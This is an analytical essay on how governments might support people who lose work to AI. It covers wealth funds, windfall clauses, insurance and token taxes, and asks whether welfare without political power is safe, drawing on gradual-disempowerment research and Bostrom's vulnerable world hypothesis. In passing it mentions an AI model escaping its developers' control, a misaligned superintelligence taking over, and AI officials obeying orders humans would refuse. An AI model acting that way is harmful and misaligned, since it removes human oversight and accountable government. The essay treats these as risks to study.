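OpenAI's public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns to citizens. AI companies would provide some of the initial money. The Next Web compares the fund with Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. The proposal called for Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up similar stakes, and would probably need an act of Congress,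 according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours individual accounts. The federal government has begun to open investment accounts for children at birth, but these can hold only index funds. Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies and extend them to young adults, workers in exposed occupations and eventually everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 would become about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after eighteen.

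Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, an AI company would instead bind itself by contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative version, the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits above 10%.

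If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion. At $3 trillion it would owe about $371 billion, or roughly $45 for each person on Earth. While profits of that size seem remote, the expected cost of signing the clause is low, which makes it easier to adopt. But the clause would provide nothing during the early years of job losses unless profits grew as fast as jobs disappeared.

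### What the programmes would cost

Unlike support for displaced workers, a universal income costs the same however few people lose their jobs.

| Programme | Recipients | Payment per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance after limited job losses | 2 million displaced workers | $30,000 | $60 billion |
| Insurance after very large job losses | 20 million displaced workers | $30,000 | $600 billion |
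| Universal income | About 270 million adults | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion |

In the first case, insurance would pay each displaced worker two and a half times as much as the universal income would, for less than a fiftieth of the total cost. Insurance would cost more than the universal income only if more than 108 million people needed support.

The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year, so insurance for two million workers would cost about 0.2% of output and insurance for 20 million about 2%. The United States could afford the smaller sum now, but the larger one would be a heavy burden. It would not be unprecedented, since American unemployment programmes paid out nearly $900 billion in the two and a half years after April 2020.

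A universal income of $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of national output, or well over half of current federal tax revenue. Even after taxing back part of the money and cutting other benefits, the government would need a very large tax increase.

AI companies could not pay for the universal income at their present size. Axios reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as near $70 billion in September 2026, and Reuters reported Anthropic's as above $65 billion at the end of July, both citing unnamed sources. If the government took all of that combined $135 billion, it could pay the universal income for about 15 days.

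Revenue is also different from profit. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

A wealth fund would also fall far short. Suppose the government owned 10% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, and paid out 4% of the stake's value each year. Each adult would receive about $21. The 5% stake discussed in July would have paid about $6 at OpenAI's valuation then. To pay every adult $12,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need $81 trillion, about two and a half times what the American economy produces in a year. Alaska built its fund from oil income, but a company that loses money has no profit to distribute, so the government might have to sell shares to pay even the $21.

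### Could growth and new taxes pay for more?

AI may make the country much richer, but ordinary growth would not be enough to pay for the universal income. In the mildest scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, beyond what the Congressional Budget Office already expects. Output is about 5% above its expected level after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty. A 5% gain in today's economy would be $1.6 trillion, which would cover only half the cost of the universal income even if the government taxed away the entire gain.

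That growth would lower federal debt after thirty years by 39 percentage points, from the 175% of GDP now projected to 136%. But about 30 of those points come from public spending falling relative to national income. For example, benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let retirees and public services fall so far behind. If politicians raised spending to prevent this, much of the improvement would disappear, leaving less room for new programmes.

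Two of the scenarios also include job losses. Employment falls by 2% in one and by 6% in the most severe, where all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. About 160 million Americans work, so roughly 3.2 million people would lose their jobs in the first case and 9.6 million in the second. Supporting each of them at $30,000 a year would cost about $96 billion or $288 billion annually. The government could afford either sum if it can tax the people who gain.

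OpenAI proposes shifting taxation from payrolls towards corporate income and capital gains, and taxing automated labour. Suppose a company replaces a worker on $60,000 with software that costs $20,000. The government loses the worker's income tax and $9,180 in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare. If the company keeps its saving of about $45,000, which includes its half of the payroll tax, as profit, corporation tax at 21% brings in about $9,400. This roughly replaces the payroll tax but not the income tax, and the money does not go to the same programmes. If competition forces the company to cut its prices instead, customers benefit and the government collects much less.

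Taxing the use of AI would raise money even from companies that make no profit. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use that the seller would collect. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, by which companies usually charge for their models. In August, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced a bill for such a tax, with a rate that would rise with unemployment. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly combines a tax on AI use with a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50% tax on excess profits. But a company could avoid a tax on token sales by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A high rate might therefore push customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

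### What could be ready in a fast transition?

Job losses may come suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. A programme that takes five years to set up would come too late for the people who needed it most.

Unemployment insurance is the best starting point, because it already identifies people who have lost jobs and pays them. But many states run it on old computer systems. During the pandemic these systems struggled with the number of claims, took months to handle emergency extensions and, by Anthropic's account, made billions of dollars in improper payments. Replacing the systems would be useful even if AI never caused mass unemployment.

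The government can also pay almost everyone quickly. In 2020, the first pandemic payments reached bank accounts within about three weeks of Congress approving them. A few such payments could help families while officials process their insurance claims, though the government could not afford them every month.

A negative income tax would be cheaper than a universal income but harder to run. American tax authorities calculate a person's income after the end of the year, and employers report individual wages to the states only every quarter, which is too slow for someone who loses her job in March and needs help in April. Since 2013, Britain has required employers to report wages each time they pay them, so it has more of the information it would need. The United States would have to build a comparable system or accept many wrong payments.

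Wage insurance could help early on, while other jobs still existed. The United States has used it in a programme for some older workers displaced by trade, so the government would not have to design it from nothing. Wealth funds, new capital accounts and windfall contracts would come too late to replace wages in a transition that took only a few years.

Political delay may be a greater obstacle than administering the programmes. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* describes a bill for a commission that would make its final recommendations 13 months after the bill became law. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險* relays New York Times reporting that most of the proposals on AI and jobs have stalled because Republicans have largely followed Trump's hands-off approach. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they will have to reintroduce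 the bills and get them past a filibuster and a possible veto.

### Why are AI companies proposing this?

The companies recommend programmes that governments would have to enact and taxpayers would mostly have to fund. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's paper acknowledges that the gains could concentrate in a few "firms like OpenAI". Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics call the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". These critics suspect that promises of future welfare will make the public more tolerant of rapid deployment now.

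OpenAI's record gives some grounds for suspicion. The safety half of its April plan calls for audits of the most capable models and a system for reporting incidents. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, included both. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio also allows for a more sympathetic explanation, that OpenAI objected to the details or to a state making rules it thought should be national.

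The money the companies have offered is small compared with the problem. OpenAI's 14 grants share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Anthropic has committed $350 million to economic research and a fellowship programme. At $30,000 each, that sum would support fewer than 12,000 displaced workers for a year. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, including ones private firms do not normally pay for, but it has not said how much it would contribute.

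Spill's *The politics of jobless prosperity* argues that the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a social contract. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* accepts that the company's self-interest is a reason for caution, but considers its plan more comprehensive than anything public bodies have produced. Both points can be right. Longer unemployment insurance would help a laid-off worker whatever OpenAI's motives were, and Wyden promoted it before OpenAI did.

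Anthropic's proposals also go beyond compensation. If unemployment approached 10% and the economy could no longer adapt, it would support rules to slow the replacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic only wants people to tolerate fast deployment. However, the rules would begin after millions of people had lost their jobs, and they would do little about dangerous models.

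A company could show that it was serious by supporting a tax it would have to pay, such as Casar's or Kelly's, or by signing a windfall clause before it knew whether it would become rich. Even sincere welfare promises are no substitute for safety rules. The evidence that cash payments change political attitudes is also weak, so it is doubtful that they would increase public tolerance much.

### Would a government with AI shares still regulate AI?

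A public wealth fund could also create a conflict of interest. If the state owns part of an AI company, a rule that delays a dangerous model may reduce the value of the state's own investment. Abdullahi (2026) raises this concern in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, and Artvoice interprets the offer as an attempt to make the government a partner instead of a regulator. Trump has similarly said that the American public would essentially become "a partner".

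For ordinary voters, the incentive would be tiny at first. If a new safety rule cut the value of a 10% stake in a $1.4 trillion company by a fifth, the government would lose $28 billion on paper, but each adult's yearly payment would fall only from $21 to about $17. Few people would accept a greater risk of catastrophe for $4. Officials might care more, because a $28 billion loss would embarrass them and they might hope to use the fund for other purposes.

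The critical essay *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the fund's incentives perverse and doubts that 5% could cover the damage AI might do. A larger fund would answer the second objection but worsen the first. A small fund would give voters little reason to oppose regulation, though it would not replace anyone's wages. If the fund paid enough to live on, every household would depend on the industry's profits, and a politician who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would be threatening people's incomes.

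Supporters can reply that the government already has a financial interest in AI, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, and that it still regulates profitable industries. They could also propose independent managers for the fund, separate from the safety regulator, and a limit on how much the fund may invest in AI developers. OpenAI describes a diversified fund that would include other businesses. Diversification would weaken the incentive to protect AI companies, but it would also give the public a smaller share of AI profits if those profits went mainly to a few developers.

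## Is the transition safe if people are provided for but have no power?

If most households lived on payments from an AI wealth fund, they would depend on whoever decided each year whether to keep paying. Several writers think this dependence would be dangerous even if controls on models and chips worked perfectly. In their scenarios, governments and companies gradually stop needing people and then stop serving them, even though nobody steals a model, no AI disobeys its owner and no plotters use AI to seize power.

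### Why governments and companies have looked after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed version of the argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Advanced AI will remove most of that need.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will drift away from their interests.
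4. People will lose the means to reverse the drift.

If all four premises are true, controlling models cannot be enough to make the transition safe. Even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners could have less and less reason to care about anyone else.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have at least as much influence because institutions depend on them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it. A government that wants a skilled workforce has to build schools. A government also cannot treat soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might refuse orders. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend, and labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century.

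The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that European elites accepted wider voting rights and public welfare because they feared strikes and revolution. Strikes cannot stop a factory that runs without workers, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests early. He cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and reduced unrest with it. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, but someone who owned enough robots would not need other people's labor. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

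Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the intelligence curse in their 2025 essay series of that name. The term comes from the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals often have poor populations and bad governments. They argue that a government funded by AI has as little reason to invest in its citizens as one funded by oil. They want stronger democratic institutions, and they want developers to build tools that make people more productive so that they keep their economic value for longer.

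The first premise is only partly true. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in February 1918, during a war that required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them to fight. The more such reforms came from persuasion and conscience, the less power people stand to lose when their labour loses its value.

Suppose a ruling elite cares only about national output, and welfare costs a tenth of that output. Suppose also that without welfare, workers would produce a quarter less because they would be sicker, less skilled and more often on strike. If labour accounts for 60% of output, ending welfare would lose the elite 15% of output to save 10%, so they would keep paying for it. If labour's share fell below 40%, they would gain by ending it. At a share of 10%, they would lose only 2.5% of output.

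If AI made the economy ten times larger, though, the same payments would cost only 1% of output, and even the 2.5% loss would justify continuing them. But people might still be unable to buy what they needed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing expensive while entertainment was almost free. They call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs, and relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and the state.

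### What governments did with oil money

Oil offers a partial test of the argument, because a government can receive a large income from it while employing few people. Equatorial Guinea began producing large amounts of offshore oil in the 1990s. Its income per person rose to one of the highest in Africa, but most people stayed poor, and Teodoro Obiang, who had taken power in a 1979 coup, remained president.

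Saudi Arabia has been much more generous to its citizens, who pay no personal income tax. They do not elect a national parliament, however. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the king promised about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits. The government also banned demonstrations and gave citizens no more control over how it used the rest of its money.

Norway does not fit the pattern, as it has large oil reserves and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a parliamentary democracy since the 1880s and had given all adults the vote by 1913, long before companies found the oil in 1969. Parliament set up a fund in 1990 to invest the oil income, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return.

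This suggests that institutions that exist before a windfall can keep it under public control. When the oil money arrived, Norwegian voters, courts and newspapers could already hold ministers to account, while Equatorial Guinea was ruled by a dictator. But Norway has also continued to need its people, who pay high taxes on their wages and mostly work outside the oil industry. Advanced AI might leave a country with Norway's laws but no need for workers, a combination no oil state has had.

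Oil fields also cannot move abroad, which helps Norway tax oil profits at 78%. An AI company can shift its profits more easily. Carvalho describes how it could put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, leaving other governments little profit to tax.

The wider evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001, Michael Ross found that among 113 countries, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Oil may therefore help existing dictators more than it creates new ones. If AI has a similar effect, established democracies have less to fear than Carvalho or Kulveit and colleagues suggest, although citizens of dictatorships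 have more.

### Payments that people cannot defend

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to job losses and leave people unable to afford to survive. It recommends meeting people's economic needs as one way to manage the danger. On that view, welfare would directly prevent some of the harm.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that redistribution could help but think it would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Today the government needs its citizens' taxes, which gives them some power over it. If most citizens lived on government payments, they would need the government more than it needed them. An official could then ignore a critic's vote and also threaten her income.

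Saudi Arabia illustrates how such payments can change. In 2016, the government cut allowances for public employees, but restored them the following year after widespread discontent. In 2020, after oil prices collapsed, it ended a monthly cost-of-living payment to state employees and raised value-added tax from 5% to 15%. The people affected could not vote the government out over either decision. The 2017 reversal shows that public employees had some influence, but they also ran the government's offices, a source of influence that people who had lost their jobs to AI would lack.

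Voters can lose payments too. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker of Alaska cut the state's yearly oil dividend by about half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who promised to pay the full amount, but the legislature has usually approved less than the old formula would provide. Voting gave people a way to fight for the money but did not guarantee it. Still, the state has continued to pay, and politicians have to defend the amount at every election.

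If the argument is right, income without political power is not enough, and accountable institutions matter more than the size of the payment. Voters could later increase a payment that was too small, but people with no power could lose even a large one at any time. Income still matters, because someone who cannot pay her rent will find it hard to attend a meeting or help organise a protest.

Giving people property instead of payments would protect them better, because a government would have to take away something they owned rather than end a programme. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed giving citizens control over shares of compute for this reason. The protection is limited, however, because property rights depend on courts and police, and owners can lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial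 revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Carvalho would use competition law to stop companies accumulating control of the economy, even when consumer prices were low. He would also choose some legislators and minor officials at random from the population. People chosen this way would not need campaign donors, so AI companies would have one less way to influence them. But they would have little experience with complicated laws, and might rely on advice from the same companies or their models.

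### The Pope's question about control

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching, raises the question of power. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter about industrial workers. That earlier letter defended both fair wages, which gave workers an income, and the right to form associations, which gave them some means of protecting it.

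In Social Europe, the United Nations economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato interprets the new encyclical as being about who controls the infrastructure of AI, not who profits from it. By his account, the Pope treats concentrated control as a moral and political problem that societies can change, rather than an inevitable result of the technology, but does not offer a plan for regulation.

Fortunato's comparison with China shows why state control would not be enough. The Chinese state expects companies in strategic technology to serve its aims, so it has avoided depending on private firms. But this moves unaccountable power from companies to the ruling party instead of removing it. A wealth fund with non-voting shares in AI companies would give citizens money but no control, while one with voting shares would give control to the officials who ran it. Citizens would gain control only if they could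 direct or dismiss those officials.

Control and profit are also harder to separate than Fortunato's reading suggests. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, advertising and political campaigns, then use the influence it gains to make more profit. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between the economy, culture and the state. Redistributing profits could therefore weaken a company's political power, even if that isn't the aim.

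### Would democracy respond?

Barak expects voters to respond if AI makes a few people rich and leaves many without work. Voters keep the power to tax as long as elections work, and a majority who had lost their income would have a strong reason to use it.

The example of pensioners supports his case. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet democracies pay them large sums. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that higher Social Security benefits can explain the entire fall. He also thinks politicians could not end the programme, despite its cost. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must be economically useful to defend their benefits. Supporters of the idea could reply that workers protect pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to retire. If AI replaced nearly all workers, fewer working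 voters would be left to defend the payments, but almost the whole electorate would have an interest in keeping them.

Carvalho gives an example of how the rich might escape taxation. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, and pays more tax when it hires gardeners or buys food. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no sales or wages to tax. It is hard to imagine this happening soon, because robots need advanced chips, and Carvalho notes elsewhere that one company in Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors. A government could also tax the family's land and machines directly.

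Taxing across borders is a bigger problem for Barak's argument. France raised its top income tax rates steeply in 2013 and dropped the policy in 2014. Carvalho reports that it drove top earners out of the country and raised very little revenue. Voters in a country without a leading AI company would have even more trouble taxing one based in California. Barak's argument is therefore much stronger for Americans than for most other people, who might lose jobs to companies their governments cannot tax.

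Barak's claim also depends on elections continuing to work, which the argument about disempowerment puts in doubt. Officials have to count votes honestly, and the police and army have to accept the result. At present, a leader who ignored an election would need many people to help him, but Barak worries that AI officials would carry out orders that human officials might refuse. His claim is best understood as a reason to protect elections, because people's incomes would depend on them.

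### Could AI defend the people who use it?

AI might also give ordinary people new sources of influence. Someone who could not afford a lawyer could have an AI read a new law, find the clause that reduced her benefit and help her appeal. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with decisions made too fast for humans to follow.

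Such a delegate would be useful only while its user could count on keeping access to it. Social Europe reports that European users had no warning and no way to appeal when Anthropic withdrew its most capable models in June 2026. A delegate that runs on a company's servers could be withdrawn in the same way, perhaps during a dispute with that company or its government. A delegate built on an open-weight model would avoid this problem, but strict control of dangerous models might limit how capable it could be.

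Wealthy people could also buy far more help from AI. If a company ran a million AI lobbyists and each voter had one assistant, voters would be better informed than they are today but might have less influence. An assistant cannot replace a strike or a vote. It can write an excellent appeal, but someone with authority still has to read it and have a reason to act.

Even faithful assistants might speed up the drift. Suppose millions of people tell their AI systems to invest their savings for the highest return. The systems might all choose the companies that replace workers fastest, because those companies have the lowest costs. Each system would have done what its owner asked, but together they would have made it harder for the owners to find work. Assistants could help people coordinate to avoid this, but only if somebody designed them and the surrounding institutions to do so. The objection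 is right that faithful assistants are a valuable safeguard, but they need accountable institutions to be effective.

### Will human work lose its value?

There are economic reasons to doubt the second premise. In 2023, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to cause mass joblessness, and that it was more likely to lower many people's wages. Carvalho quotes their view as the main alternative to his scenario.

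One reason for doubt is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every task, companies will get the most from limited compute by using it where its advantage is greatest and employing people for the rest. Some work for people is therefore likely to remain, but it may not pay well. If an AI system can do an hour's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more for the same result. Wages would stay higher in jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare, and in physical work that robots do badly.

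Carvalho adds that people may become less capable as AI improves. One of Google DeepMind's programming systems went from performing like an average competitor to beating 85% of participants. A student who reads about this may decide that programming is not worth learning. With fewer skilled programmers in the next generation, the same system would beat a larger share of participants. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements of it for AI, and cheap AI tutors could have the opposite effect.

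*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, explicitly or not. If progress stopped well short of replacing most workers, governments would still need them, and the argument would be much weaker. AI that matched people at most cognitive work would weaken workers' position considerably, but many physical jobs might remain until robots improved. The economists' objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will soon become economically unnecessary. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they will lose some bargaining power, because that would begin long before the last job disappeared.

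### Would people notice in time?

A slow change gives voters several elections to respond. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs such as a falling share of national income going to workers, more company decisions made mainly by AI, and laws too complex for people to understand. Governments could also watch how much of their revenue comes from wages. Income and payroll taxes now supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people who work.

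Prosperity could hide people's loss of power. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Voters who were getting richer might see little reason to restrict AI. Competition between countries would also make restrictions harder, since a country that kept people in charge of decisions might act more slowly and fall behind. The most powerful countries could then be those where people had the least influence.

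Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe people can still intervene. Their claim that the loss of power could become permanent is the hardest to test. Dictatorships that looked secure have often fallen, but all of them depended on human soldiers and officials. Their falls are therefore only weak evidence that people could recover power from a state run by AI, and history cannot show that recovery would be impossible either.

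### When would this count as unsafe?

If a safe transition is one without catastrophe, relative disempowerment is a borderline case. Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe even if everyone lived well. A supporter of the control-first view who worries only about mass death or AI escaping human control could disagree. For that person, welfare without power becomes unsafe only if it leads to deprivation or weakens society so much that a later shock causes a disaster. This could happen, but it requires several uncertain steps.

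The argument is stronger if safety means that no small group can use AI to take power. Carvalho describes an elite that no longer needs anyone else, and payments from that elite would not protect everyone else from it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which no human group is in charge because competing institutions have handed their decisions to AI systems. That future would count as safe if safety meant only that no human group had seized power.

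Someone who takes "safe" to mean politically and economically stable could reach the opposite verdict. A government that paid everyone enough and stopped every protest before it began might be very stable. People who consider that future unsafe must want something besides stability, such as the ability to remove a bad government. If they want that ability, they don't need to predict whether the payments will stop, because people would have lost it even while they were still being paid.

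## Can social reform wait until AI is under control?

If people need the power to remove a bad government, reformers have to decide whether to secure that power before AI is under control, at the same time or afterwards. People who want to control AI first can also want such reforms and better welfare without believing that safety depends on either. Some think trust changes too slowly to help, or that even a much fairer society would contain a few people willing to destroy it. Others expect advanced AI to help design better reforms later, or fear that pushing for redistribution would lose the votes needed to pass safety rules.

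### How fast can trust change?

Trust in institutions usually changes by less than one percentage point a year. In The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*, researchers who combined thousands of surveys report that average trust in government fell by 7.3 points in democracies between 1990 and 2019, and trust in parliament by 8.4 points. Trust in the police rose by about 12.5 points, so distrust of politicians did not spread to every public body. Even if trust in an institution rose as fast as trust in the police did, it would gain only about two points in five years.

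Trust can fall much faster. In the United States, trust in the national government dropped from 73% in 1958 to 24% in 2021, according to UN DESA's *Trust in public institutions*. Most of the fall came between 1964 and 1974, the decade of the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal. Trust jumped to about 60% after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but the gain soon disappeared. Valgarðsson writes in *Can political trust be rebuilt?* that "trust is easy to break and difficult to rebuild." He thinks more equal societies and randomly selected citizens' assemblies might help, but only slowly.

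A single institution can sometimes regain public trust quickly. In 2004 the new government of Georgia, in the Caucasus, dismissed its entire traffic police, who were notorious for taking bribes, and hired a smaller, better-paid force. Surveys found that the share of Georgians with confidence in the police rose from about one in ten before the reform to more than eight in ten by about 2011. Few governments could dismiss a whole police force, and this one had just come to power in a peaceful revolution. But the example is still relevant to an AI testing agency, which would resemble a police force more than a parliament because it would enforce rules rather than make them.

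AI forecasts vary more than these rates of change. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy.

If Irving is right, governments will have to manage with roughly the trust they have now. Only reforms that work within three years would help, such as hiring skilled testers or protecting engineers who report dangers. If advanced AI takes 20 years, reformers have time to change much more. Social reform would also matter more, because controls would have to last through five presidential elections and would therefore need wider public acceptance.

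The argument that reform takes too long is also much weaker against welfare than against trust. The United States sent its first pandemic payments within weeks. An agency can also become trustworthy before public opinion of it improves.

### A few people among eight billion

Even if trust and welfare improved quickly, they might not stop the most dangerous people. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

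The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

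A simple calculation shows the problem for social reform. Suppose one person in a million would misuse a capability that could end civilisation.

- If all eight billion people had access, about 8,000 would misuse it.
- If social improvement halved the share of such people, 4,000 would remain.
- If only 10,000 people had access, the expected number would be 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance that the group included even one.

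Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is unknown, and is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. A residual of 8,000 people covers about 3.9 of these tenfold ranges and a residual of 4,000 covers about 3.6, so halving it cuts the risk by about 8%. To halve the risk, social improvement would have to reduce the residual from 8,000 to about 90.

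The figure of 0.01 depends on strong assumptions, including that governments can limit access. If a developer published the weights of such a model and ten million people could run it, the expected number would be ten.

The calculation also assumes that the 10,000 are typical. Careful screening could make them safer than average, but positions of great power may attract people who want to abuse them. If the 10,000 were 100 times as likely as other people to misuse the capability, the expected number of misusers among them would be one. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial, so no court tested the evidence, but the case illustrates how little limiting access helps if the attacker is an insider.

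Turnover increases the danger because each new employee might be the wrong person. The calculation counts only people who want to cause destruction. It leaves out the risk that a small group will use its exclusive access to seize power, or that an AI model will escape its developers' control.

Bostrom regards limiting access to a technology as a temporary defence. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could help for several years, while the technology still required rare skills. Once anyone could use it, he thinks preventing disaster might require monitoring the whole population. In his most extreme illustration, each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers intervene if they see something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

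Such a system would need officers who did not abuse it, and Bostrom acknowledges it could help despots suppress rebellion. Yet he notes that his hypothesis alone does not require legitimate government. A single superpower that forced safety measures on everyone else would satisfy it. Anyone who also wants to prevent tyranny therefore has a stronger reason to reform institutions before giving them these powers.

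Social reform is more promising as a way to improve relations between states. If only a few states held a dangerous technology, even a small shift towards peaceful aims could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom contrasts this with the nearly impossible task of changing the mind of every potential mass murderer.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or similar threats. He also worries that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. The absence of a trend would be more reassuring about gradual change than about a sudden breakthrough.

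Bostrom's argument doesn't support waiting, either. He points out that governments tried for decades to remove the danger of nuclear war and failed, although everyone accepted that the danger was real. A surveillance system or an international authority would take years to build, and a new threat might emerge with little warning.

### What can people leave to superintelligence?

Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem that matters beforehand. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over whatever other reforms had been made, while people could ask an aligned one to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject this "all or nothing" view, though they agree that some work can wait. Searching for new medicines now, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it much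 faster.

They propose that people prepare for a problem now, rather than wait, if it will arise before AI can help enough with it or if the chance to solve it will disappear before then.

An opportunity for reform can disappear because early laws and habits set precedents, or because a solution takes years to put in place. It can also disappear once people know who has won the AI race. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could agree to share while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have no reason to offer this afterwards.

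For welfare and institutional reform, the tests give different answers depending on the measure.

| Reform | Does the problem arise early? | Does the chance disappear early? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income levels in a very rich, automated economy | No | Probably not | Mostly |
| Insurance for people who lose their jobs | Yes, if layoffs come before superintelligence | Partly, because payment systems take time to replace | No |
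| A public claim on future AI profits | Not necessarily | Yes, once the winners are known | No |
| Limits on how leaders may use AI | Yes | Yes, once someone has seized power | No |
| Higher trust throughout society | Only if an emergency comes early | Yes, because trust grows slowly | No, but it may come too late |

Parliaments could later use better economic advice from AI to adjust the size of a payment, but they might find it much harder to create a right to that payment once a few companies owned most of the economy. This is also a reason for companies to sign a windfall clause early.

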